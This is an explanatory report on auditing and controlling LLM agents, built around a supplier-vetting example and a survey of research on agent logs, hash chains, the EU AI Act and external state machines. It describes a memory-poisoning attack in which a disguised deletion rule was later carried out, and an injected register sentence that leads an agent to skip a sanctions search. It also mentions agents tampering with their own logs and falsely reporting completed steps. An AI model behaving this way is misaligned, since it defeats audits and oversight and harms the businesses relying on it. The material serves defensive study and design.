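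Only some side effects are reversible. A developer can restore a database from a backup, but can only follow a sent email with a correction. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, argue that such external effects must stay traceable to the internal state that authorised them. They surveyed 435 works and found far more research on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how they recover from a bad state.

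They also warn that a summary can do well on general tests of recall but still lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs. In run E, the register had two firms called Halden Fittings. If the scaffold replaced the first steps with the summary "Halden Fittings is active", the model would lose the registration number and have to guess which firm to check. An auditor therefore needs both the original messages and the summary.

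### A graph of components and events

Few people will read a log with thousands of entries from start to finish. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, convert logs into a graph that a program can search. They call it Agent-BOM, after the bill of materials that lists the components of a piece of software. The graph of a system *S* is

$$B_S = (A, V, E, \alpha)$$

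$A$ is the set of agents, $V$ the nodes and $E$ the arrows between them. The function $\alpha$ attaches attributes, such as where a piece of text came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

There are two kinds of nodes. Static nodes represent the components that exist before the run: the model, the prompt, the tools, the code and any long-term memory. Runtime nodes represent what happens during the run, in order: the external input, goal, context, reasoning, decision, action and resulting observation. Arrows connect components to each other, successive events to each other, and events to the components they used. In systems with several agents, arrows also represent the messages between them.

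The arrows between events and components are useful when a component turns out to be faulty. If the department learned that version 7 of the sanctions tool had ignored names with accents, it could start at that tool's node and follow the arrows to every search that had used it.

An audit rule in this system has four parts:

$$\mathcal{R} = \langle v_{entry}, \mathcal{P}_{back}, \mathcal{P}_{fwd}, \mathcal{C} \rangle$$

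The search starts at a suspicious node $v_{entry}$, follows the arrows back to a source ($\mathcal{P}_{back}$) and forward to the effects ($\mathcal{P}_{fwd}$), and then tests the conditions $\mathcal{C}$. For example, a supplier's register entry might contain the sentence "This company has already passed sanctions screening", which leads an agent to skip the sanctions search. A rule might start at the decision to skip, trace it back to the supplier's text and forward to the approval, and report a breach if the source is untrusted and the approval took effect.

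Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the graph on four staged attacks in OpenClaw, a program for running agents, with GPT-5 as the model. In one, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's workspace as a maintenance rule, and the agent stored it in long-term memory. In a later session, it retrieved the rule and carried it out. The graph connected the deletion to the attacker's message from the earlier session. Together, the four attacks covered all ten categories in the OWASP Agentic Top 10, a published list of risks for agents.

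The audit system reconstructed all four attacks, but the researchers had written its rules for the same ten categories. They report no tests on harmless runs, so the false alarm rate is unknown. They also did not compare auditing with the graph to auditing with ordinary logs. They acknowledge that an incomplete log produces an incomplete graph, and they assume that nobody can tamper with the graph's underlying data. The reasoning nodes can be no more reliable than the record of the model's reasons.

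### A report on each requirement

Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, organise a log by what the user asked for. They split the task into requirements and track three things for each requirement *r* at each step *t*. The commitment $\beta_t(r)$ is 1 if the agent's next action shows that it treats the requirement as settled. The internal evidence $\epsilon^{int}_t(r)$ is 1 if something the agent wrote supports this, and the external evidence $\epsilon^{ext}_t(r)$ is 1 if a tool result does. A fixed rule turns the three values into a label:

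$$\gamma_t(r) = f\big(\beta_t(r),\ \epsilon^{int}_t(r),\ \epsilon^{ext}_t(r)\big)$$

The table shows four of the eight possible combinations, for the requirement that neither the company nor its owners are on the sanctions list.

| What the agent did | $\beta$ | $\epsilon^{int}$ | $\epsilon^{ext}$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: searched, found no match and moved on | 1 | 0 | 1 | Externally grounded |
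| Run B: approved without searching | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ungrounded |
| Wrote "neither firm nor owners are sanctioned" and approved without searching | 1 | 1 | 0 | Self-grounded |
| Found no match, then searched again as if it had no result | 0 | 0 | 1 | Missed external evidence |

The third row is a problem for compliance audits because Vineis and colleagues count a self-grounded requirement as consistent with the evidence, even though its only support is the agent's own statement. That may be acceptable for a question the model can answer from memory, but the purchasing department should accept only external evidence.

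To build the report, a language model reads the log step by step and proposes values for each requirement, each with a pointer to the log entry that supports it. An ordinary program rejects any proposal whose pointer leads to a missing or unsuitable entry, then calculates the labels. Finally, a language model writes an explanation for non-specialists using only the report.

The evaluation used 548 logs of agents that answered questions with tools such as web search. For 32 of them, a person built a reference report from the original log. Fidelity was the share of requirements at each step that a generated report reproduced without error. It averaged 0.816 for the method and 0.061 when the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled in the whole report from a single prompt. The comparison covered 63 reports because one attempt at direct prompting failed.

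The gap is partly due to the strict measure, which counts a requirement as an error if even one value is wrong. A stronger model might also do much better from a single prompt. The method's score varied from 0.904 for one kind of agent to 0.644 for another, so an auditor would still need to check the report against the log.

The human evaluation also tested how far a judge model can replace people in rating the final explanations. The table gives the share of explanations whose overall quality the people and the model each rated positively.

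| Source of the explanation | Human | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| The structured report | 97% | 91% |
| The raw log, by direct prompting | 22% | 83% |

The judge accepted most of the explanations that people rejected. Vineis and colleagues suggest that the judge may give more weight to fluent writing. The same problem is likely to occur when one model summarises an agent's log and a second model approves the summary.

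### Hash chains and witnesses

A log is weak evidence if the organisation that keeps it could have changed it. A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. A hash function $H$ turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a completely different one. In a chain, the fingerprint $h_i$ of each record depends on its content $r_i$ and on the previous fingerprint:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

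The sign $\|$ joins the two pieces of text. Suppose that in another run the sanctions tool finds Varga on the list, and the agent approves the firm anyway. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Record | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sanctions: match for Varga | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Bank: account in company's name | 7c1e | a90d |
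| 3 | Approve | a90d | 42f8 |

If someone changes record 1 to "no match", its fingerprint becomes, say, e305. Record 2 still contains 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

The chain does not reveal an omission. If the recorder never wrote record 1, the chain would start with the bank check and all its fingerprints would match. Someone could also delete record 1 afterwards and recalculate the fingerprints of the other two.

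Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that keeps such a chain for an agent's actions. The article states that a chain held by the operator proves that nobody altered or reordered the records, but not that they are complete. The first claim is too strong, because an operator who can recalculate the chain after deleting a record can also do so after editing one.

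An outside witness closes most of this gap. At regular intervals, it stores the number of records and the latest fingerprint. If the witness has stored "3 records, 42f8", a chain rebuilt after the edit will end in a different fingerprint, and a chain rebuilt after the deletion will have only two records. The witness does not need to see the records, but it must be independent, because a witness that the operator runs proves nothing to a customer. Kuan plans to fund the project with a paid witness service. The project's adopters so far are mostly engineers and security researchers who are trying it out.

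A witness cannot detect an action that nobody recorded or a record that was false from the start. For those, an auditor needs a second source, such as the sanctions provider's own list of the searches it received.

### Keeping logs safe, private and affordable

An agent may interfere with its own log, as agents did in July 2026. Kuan's package runs inside the agent's program, where an agent that can execute code might be able to switch it off. A gateway that all requests to the model must pass through is harder to avoid. But a gateway does not capture calls to tools that run locally, as Wang points out, so each tool should also record the calls it receives. The agent should have no password for the log storage, and the recorder should be able to add entries but not change or delete them.

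A full log of supplier checks contains owners' names and bank details. Kuan's package stores only fingerprints and a summary of a tool's arguments, and it removes from the summary anything that looks like a password or personal data in a common format. An auditor could calculate the fingerprint for "Varga" and see that it doesn't match the recorded one, but would have to guess that the agent had typed "Vargas". Fingerprints also protect names poorly, since anyone with a list of likely names can calculate their fingerprints and compare.

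The department may also have to delete personal data. Deleting a record would break the chain, so it is better to chain only the records' fingerprints and store their content separately. The department can then delete content without breaking the chain, although nobody can audit that content afterwards.

The storage cost depends on how the scaffold saves the context. If the first context has *c* tokens and each step adds *s* more, saving the full context at each of *K* steps takes

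$$Kc + \frac{sK(K-1)}{2}$$

tokens. With a first context of 2,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, a fifty-step run takes about 1.3 million tokens. Saving each addition only once takes 52,000, about a twenty-fifth as much. This is enough to rebuild every context if the scaffold only appends. After each compaction, it has to save the new context in full.

At about four bytes per token, even the wasteful method needs only about 5 megabytes per run for a procedure of this length. Storage becomes a problem for runs of millions of tokens, and for snapshots of whole databases or file systems. An organisation can keep the snapshots for a few months, while forking is still likely to be possible, and the text for as long as someone might dispute the decision.

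### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to technically allow "the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant for identifying risks and substantial modifications, for monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market, or for monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.

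The Act requires systems to log events and does not mention the model's reasoning. It specifies what the logs must include only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act does not specify how much detail an event needs. A trace with tool names but no arguments might satisfy the wording of Article 12, even though it could not show whether the agent had searched for every owner.

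Article 86 comes closer to requiring reasons. When a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person has a right to have the deployer explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article does not prescribe what the log must contain.

The logging duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The earlier date would apply to a bank's agent that assesses individuals for loans. The supplier agent vets companies, so it is probably not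 a high-risk system.

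## Moving the procedure and the task state out of the prompt

A good log lets an auditor see that run B skipped the sanctions search, but only after the agent has approved the firm. A developer can instead build the agent so that it cannot skip the search. An ordinary program outside the model holds the procedure, the task state or both, and the model decides only what to do within the current step.

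### The supplier procedure as a state machine

For the supplier agent, this program could be a state machine with seven states. In each state, the agent has at most one tool.

| State | Tool the agent has | What the program stores | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register | Company register | Registration number, active or not | 2 |
| 2. Owners | Owners | Names of the owners | 3 |
| 3. Sanctions | Sanctions search | Match or no match for each name | 4 |
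| 4. Bank | Bank account | Account holder | 5 |
| 5. Insurance | Liability cover | Expiry date | 6 |
| 6. Credit | Credit score | Score | 7 |
| 7. Decision | None | Approve or refuse, with a reason | End |

The program moves on only when the tool has returned a result, so if a tool fails, the run stays in the same state and the agent tries again. The program accepts an approval only if all six stored results meet the requirements. Run B can't happen, because once the owners check is done, the agent can call only the sanctions search. If the program also fills in the stored names for that search, the model can't enter "Vargas" instead of "Varga".

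Run E can still happen, because the program passes on the registration number of whichever Halden Fittings the model picks.

The program could also take over most of the model's remaining work, since comparing a credit score with 60 doesn't require a language model. In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) recommend using a model at run time only for work that benefits from interpretation, planning or code generation. In this procedure, that might be choosing between two firms with the same name, or judging whether a partial match on the sanctions list is the same person.

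### The same procedures, whole or one step at a time

Schabert and Peters tested this idea in 15,475 trials. They gave four open-weight models procedures from 13 business domains, such as patient intake and the classification of dangerous goods. Each model attempted each task twice, once with the whole procedure in the prompt and once with a server releasing the same procedure one instruction at a time. In the second condition, the model carried out each instruction and reported a structured result before receiving the next.

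To measure whether a run followed its procedure, they compared the set $C$ of tools the model called with the set $N$ of tools they expected:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C \cap N|}{|N|}$$

A run counts as adherent if its coverage is at least 0.5. Grounded accuracy is the share of all runs that are both adherent and correct. Raw accuracy also counts correct answers from runs that are not adherent. The results below cover 12 domains, because the thirteenth branches too widely for the threshold to make sense.

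| Model | Adherence, whole → stepwise | Grounded accuracy, whole → stepwise | Change in raw accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 61.0% → 67.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 78.6% → 79.0% | −2.5 points |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 84.8% → 82.0% | −4.7 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 85.5% → 83.8% | −3.8 points |

Ungrounded answers fell from 2.1–4.5% of trials to 0.2–0.3%. In the business verification domain, their share of each model's correct answers fell from 31–49% to 0–8%.

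The smallest model, Ministral, gained 6.5 points of grounded accuracy. About two-thirds of this gain reflects fewer ungrounded answers, and the rise in its raw accuracy was not statistically significant. All three larger models lost raw accuracy. The loss of ungrounded answers, which a compliance department would not have wanted, explains the whole drop for DeepSeek V3.2 and more than half of it for Kimi K2.5. GLM 5 also lost grounded accuracy, but not when every domain is weighted equally.

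Stepwise delivery helped most where agents had been ignoring the procedure. Averaged over the four models, grounded accuracy rose 39.8 points in detecting fake traffic reports and 13.3 points in patient intake. It fell 21.6 points in video classification and 14.0 points in one version of referral fraud detection. Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to branching procedures, where a model that sees only the current step cannot look ahead.

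The wording of the procedure affected accuracy more than the method of delivery. In a preliminary study with DeepSeek V3.2, the researchers rewrote informal procedures with exact tool names, explicit thresholds and words such as MUST and SHOULD. With the whole procedure in the prompt, the rewrite raised raw accuracy from 61% to 83%. It also raised the ungrounded share of correct answers from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the precise rules made it easier to infer an answer without calling the tools. When the server delivered the rewritten procedures one step at a time, accuracy was 78% and the ungrounded share was 0.2%.

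### How much of the improvement is real

The fall in ungrounded answers partly follows from the design, because the server withholds the next instruction until the model has reported on the current one. The measure is also lenient because it ignores the order of the calls, their parameters and whether the model used the results. For example, it would not flag a sanctions search that came after the approval.

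When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool instead of half, adherence was lower with stepwise delivery than with the whole prompt, at 84% versus 87% for GLM 5 and 83% versus 89% for Kimi K2.5. These two models apparently left out at least one expected call more often when they received the steps separately. But the benchmark does not list the tools that each task needs. If researchers infer the list from correct runs with the whole prompt, stepwise delivery looks worse, and if they infer it from correct stepwise runs, the whole prompt looks worse by a similar margin. The data therefore can't show whether stepwise delivery produces more complete runs for the larger models.

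The conditions also differed in several ways. In the stepwise condition, the model received shorter instructions, could not look ahead and had some extra guidance for each step. The researchers had also corrected the procedures using records from stepwise pilot runs on the same tasks, which may have favoured that condition. Stepwise delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took 2.2 to 2.8 times as long. Most of the extra cost came from resending the growing conversation at every step, which caching would make much cheaper.

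Another weakness is that the server relies on the model's report that it has completed a step. In principle, the supplier agent could report a sanctions search that it never made and receive the next instruction. In *StateGate*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) criticise graph-based agent frameworks for the same reason. Their system stores the agent's claimed progress separately from the official state, which only the controlling program can change. Before the official state advances, a validator looks for evidence such as files on disk.

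Huang and colleagues tested this on a security audit where the agent had to convert compiled software back into readable code and find a hidden flaw. A graph-based agent with checks between stages produced 25,232 readable files but analysed only 19 of them and missed the flaw. With StateGate, the agent produced 178 files, analysed them all and found the flaw. The evidence is thin because they report only one task and do not test the parts of their system separately. They also prove that compliance with an externally enforced rule does not depend on context length, but the proof assumes that the validator's error rate does not depend on it either.

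### Replacing the history with a state

In Schabert and Peters' design, the program controls the steps but the conversation still grows. SKILL.state, the system by Badhe and colleagues, removes the conversation and keeps only the structured state $\Sigma_t$. At each step, the model returns three things: its reasoning $R_t$, a set of changes to the state $\Delta\Sigma_t$, and the next action $a_t$. The program checks the changes and merges them into the state:

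$$\Sigma_{t+1} = \text{merge}(\Sigma_t, \Delta\Sigma_t)$$

It then executes the action and discards the reasoning. In the supplier example, the model might read that the sanctions search found no match and return the following, after its reasoning:

```json
{
  "state_patch": {"sanctions": "pass"},
  "action": "check_bank_account"
}
```

The next prompt contains the procedure, the updated state and the result of the bank check, but no earlier messages. Someone has to choose the state's fields in advance. One set can serve a whole domain, and the researchers used the same five fields for 100 security challenges.

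The total number of tokens a conventional agent reads over $T$ steps grows roughly with $T^2$. With SKILL.state, each prompt stays about the same length, so the total grows with $T$. In the fifty-step storage example, the conventional agent reads about 1.3 million tokens, while an agent with a state of 500 tokens would read 175,000. Doubling the number of steps raises these totals to about 5.2 million and 350,000. The difference in price may be smaller, because a server can reuse its earlier work on an unchanged history but not on a state that keeps changing.

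Badhe and colleagues first tested SKILL.state with Gemini 3 Flash in a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves, where the agent stores, moves and ships items as messages arrive. They measured accuracy as the share of correct actions, averaged over five random sequences of events.

| What the model received besides the procedure | 50 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps | Tokens over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
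| Full history | 88% | 84% | 74% | 2.6 million |
| Summary and the last three steps | 93% | 87% | 84% | 6.2 million |
| State and full history | 94% | 91% | 88% | 5.0 million |
| State and latest observation | 96% | 94% | 94% | 0.12 million |

Shorter prompts alone do not explain the advantage. When the researchers cut the conventional history to the same length for 100 steps, accuracy was 18% with only the most recent steps and 52% with a short summary. The uncapped summary in the table was probably a weak baseline, because it used more tokens than the full history it was supposed to shorten.

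In the warehouse, adding the task state to the full history brought most of the improvement, and removing the history brought the rest. In a set of security challenges, the state helped only when the history was removed. The agent solved 43.2% of the challenges with the full history, 41.8% with both and 54.2% with the state alone. The state alone also did best on τ-bench, with 58.3% in retail and 32.4% in the airline domain, compared with 48.2% and 21.8% for the full history. But removing the history harmed the larger models in Rakhsha and colleagues' text games.

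The model also has to maintain the state correctly. Gemma 4 31B scored only 42% on 100 steps, and 68% of its errors came from deleting or overwriting entries it should have kept. The program rejects malformed changes and lets the model try again, but a well-formed change can still be false. A check of the format alone would accept "sanctions: pass" even if the model had never searched.

SKILL.state assumes that the state is a sufficient statistic, meaning that a model with the state needs nothing else from the history. Suppose the owners tool returns Lind's foreign address, but the state has a field only for his name. If the bank tool later returns an account in the same country, the address could help explain the account, but the model no longer has the address. Badhe and colleagues accept that the assumption fails when nobody knows in advance what the state should contain, when a detail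 turns out to matter only later, or when the task concerns the history itself, as in auditing or explaining past actions.

### What an auditor loses with the discarded reasoning

A scaffold that removes the reasoning from the context can still log every $R_t$, along with the observation, the state changes and the action. This doesn't affect the run, because the logged reasoning never returns to the model.

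With such an archive, a state-based run is in some ways easier to audit than a conventional one. To find out what information the model had at step 40, the auditor reads the procedure, one state and one observation instead of 39 earlier steps. Reasoning from step 3 can have influenced step 40 only through the state or the results of the actions it led to. Forking the run at step 40 also requires less text, although the tools and their data must still be available.

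Without an archive, the auditor loses the model's stated reasons. Suppose the sanctions list contains a Varga born in 1961, and the model writes "sanctions: pass". The reasoning may have included the fact that the supplier's owner was born in 1984, or it may have left out the match entirely. The tool log shows the match and the state shows the verdict, but neither shows whether the model compared the birth dates. Even imperfect reasoning would give the auditor something to check against the owner's records.

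If the scaffold keeps only the final state, much more is lost. An entry like "Sanctions: pass" looks the same whether or not the model actually ran a search, and it doesn't show when the model wrote it. The scaffold therefore has to log the tool calls and every change to the state, even if the prompt contains only the latest version.

### Constraints that did not reduce variation

*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested whether an external program can also make an agent's runs more alike, using two synthetic tasks: calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten clauses of a contract. Both tasks have four steps in a fixed order. Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 27B carried out each task 100 times in each condition.

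The first version of the program fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, checked each result and limited retries. Dhage measured reproducibility as the share of runs whose complete trace exactly matched the most common trace.

| Task and model | No constraints | First version | With a structured plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract, Qwen | 79% | 68% | 100% |
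| Loans, Gemma | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract, Gemma | 56% | 38% | 100% |

The first version significantly improved reproducibility in only one of the four cases and significantly reduced it in both contract cases. Dhage traced this to the plan the model wrote before starting. The program recorded the plan but did not control its wording, so "load_document" in one run and "Load Document" in another counted as a difference. Even without constraints, successful runs used the same tools in almost the same way and gave almost the same output.

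Dhage then required the model to write its plan as a list of steps and tools, and the program rejected any list that did not match the fixed procedure. Reproducibility rose to 100% in three of the four cases. The paper's abstract reports 100% for all four, but the results show 98% for Qwen on the loans, where the model twice failed to call a tool.

This is weaker evidence for constraints than it seems. The program now logs the approved list instead of the model's own words, and only one list is valid, so the plans of all successful runs are identical by design. Most of the improvement therefore comes from removing wording differences from the measurement. The actions varied little to begin with, so the experiment can't show how well such a program would stabilise an agent whose actions do vary between runs.

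The final version used 15% to 17% fewer tokens than the unconstrained agent in every case. It made Qwen 14% to 25% faster but Gemma 41% to 47% slower. Gemma may have needed more attempts to write a valid plan, but Dhage did not count them.

### Allowing different paths to an acceptable result

A difference between "load_document" and "Load Document" doesn't matter to anyone who uses the result. Mandl and colleagues propose to define in advance which properties do matter and to let everything else vary. They write $\pi(y)$ for the relevant properties of a result $y$, and call two results equivalent if these properties are the same:

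$$y \equiv y' \iff \pi(y) = \pi(y')$$

The agent works freely in a bounded area. When a result leaves that area, a check accepts it only if $\pi(y)$ satisfies conditions fixed before the run, which the agent cannot change. Nothing the agent produces counts as official until the check accepts it.

For the supplier agent, $\pi$ could include the registration number, the result of each check with the tool call that produced it, and the decision. It would leave out the order of the checks and the wording of the reason. The only ordering rule among the six checks is that the agent must obtain the owners' names before it searches the sanctions list, which allows 360 orders. The state machine above permits just one. The exit check would accept any of the 360 if the results were sound, and it would reject run B because that run has no sanctions result.

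Mandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with a coding agent that adds a check of bank account numbers to payment software. Two runs produce code with different structures, but both versions meet all seven conditions, so the process accepts either. A third run uses a software library that is not on the approved list, so the exit check rejects it. The method can only control properties that somebody thought to include. For example, the conditions don't cover account numbers with lowercase letters, so one accepted version might allow them and another might not.

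An exit check also comes too late for anything the agent has already done in the outside world. If the supplier agent has emailed Halden Fittings to say that the company is on the sanctions list, rejecting the run doesn't recall the email. Such actions need their own check before the agent takes them. The proposal is conceptual, and Mandl and colleagues have not yet tested whether it makes processes more stable or easier to trace.

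### Two systems that store intermediate results

*AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps researchers review scientific literature over several days or weeks. The system stores the research question, the search queries and the assessment of each paper in a database, so later stages can use them without searching a conversation. Each stage has a status, such as in progress or failed. The system retries failed jobs and records the tokens and cost of every model call.

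In a prototype, 99.2% of the model's jobs finished, but this figure doesn't measure whether the assessments were correct. Samanta and colleagues have only partly built the function that restores the job queue from the database after a loss.

*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to structural engineering. Its agent turns a request into a model of a building frame or beam, validates the model, calculates its response to loads and writes a report. Each stage must use stored results instead of reconstructing them from the conversation, so a report can give a calculated load response only if the run contains the calculation.

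Across nine language models and 50 standard tasks, the full system succeeded in 82.9% of attempts, compared with 22.0% when it was restricted to generic modelling instructions. The restricted agent produced a structural model in 87.0% of attempts, but only 25.0% had the correct structure. An auditor who checked only that a model existed would have missed most of the failures.

The gap between 22.0% and 82.9% doesn't measure the benefit of storing results alone, because the restricted agent also lacked specialised guidance. Another comparison suggests that the program controlling the agent contributed little to accuracy. With GLM-5.2, the full system succeeded in 97.3% of attempts, compared with 96.7% when Qin and colleagues replaced its control program with OpenClaw's general-purpose loop but kept the engineering tools. The runs with OpenClaw's loop took almost twice as long.

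### Fixed, branching and open-ended tasks

The case for external control is strongest when a procedure has the same steps every time. In Schabert and Peters' sequential domains, 97% to 100% of adherent runs by the more capable models followed the most common path. In *dangerous goods*, GLM 5 went from six different tool sequences to one. Fixed workflows can also be more accurate. In *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026), hand-built workflows usually did better than an agent that chose freely among the same tools, and they used less computation. However, developers had tuned the workflows on practice tasks, which is work a free agent does not need.

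A procedure can have branches and still be fixed in advance. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, counts an instruction such as "if retrieval fails, retry once" as static because someone wrote the branch beforehand. A program can follow such a procedure if it selects each step from the result of the last one. Schabert and Peters leave this kind of selection to future work, so their losses in branching domains may come from their server rather than from external control in general.

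*Beyond IVR* (2026), a benchmark for customer-support agents, includes an agent with this kind of control. After each tool call, a program interprets the response, chooses the next step, and replaces both the prompt and the available tools. Customers may also ask for things that the procedure doesn't cover. *PolicyGuide* (2026) addresses rule-breaking in such conversations with a separate verifier, which compares the conversation with the stored state and reports to the agent which required steps are still missing.

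In open-ended work, nobody can list the steps beforehand. *Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of research agents, notes that fixed pipelines generalise poorly because each kind of task needs its own pipeline. For open-ended work, it is more practical to control what the agent can affect and to check what it delivers. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, works on a separate copy of the code and cannot approve its own changes.

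How strict the control should be depends on whether people can check the result and undo the action. The table adapts a scheme by Mandl and colleagues.

| | Result is easy to check | Result is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Action is reversible | Leave the agent free and check the result automatically | Accept the result, with spot checks or a later review |
| Action is irreversible | Check strictly before the action | Require human approval, or don't use a model |

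### The case for leaving capable models free

A model that sees only one step at a time will carry out a faulty procedure consistently, whereas one that sees the whole procedure can notice that a later step depends on an earlier one or that an instruction makes no sense. In a customer-service procedure, Schabert and Peters had listed the conditions for escalating a case before those for resolving it, so the agent escalated cases it should have resolved. Giving the model one step at a time was 14 points less accurate than giving it the whole prompt. After they changed the order, the difference was 4 points. They compare this to research on human organisations, where strict checklists make work more consistent but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist.

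Capable models also need less help with the procedure. In the procurement projects, DeepSeek V4 Pro needed only reasoning and an explicit plan. *DynaFlow* (2026) reports a similar result for an agent that can either answer a question directly or pass it to a group of sub-agents. After training, the agent was 87.94% accurate when it chose for itself and 88.08% accurate when it always had to use the group, and it used about 41% fewer sub-agents when it chose for itself. Before training, letting the agent choose had lowered accuracy by 10.75 points, so the choice became harmless only after the model had learned when to use the group.

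These arguments are about accuracy, but an agent can score higher by ignoring its procedure. Schabert and Peters excluded a warehouse domain because its barcode tool contradicted the answer key in 41% of cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% there when given the whole procedure and 45% when given one step at a time. It did better with the whole procedure because it took the answer from the input data instead of relying on the tool. Ignoring a broken tool might be sensible in a real warehouse, but the company would want to know that the agent had done so. If the tool worked, the agent would be skipping an inspection by ignoring it.

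For the supplier agent, the department could leave the order of the checks to the model and control only the approval. A program would collect the results directly from the tools and refuse approval until it had all six. This would have stopped run B while still letting the model look ahead or repeat a check that seemed wrong. It would not stop a capable model from choosing the wrong Halden Fittings, so the department might also require a person to confirm the registration number whenever the register returns more than one firm.
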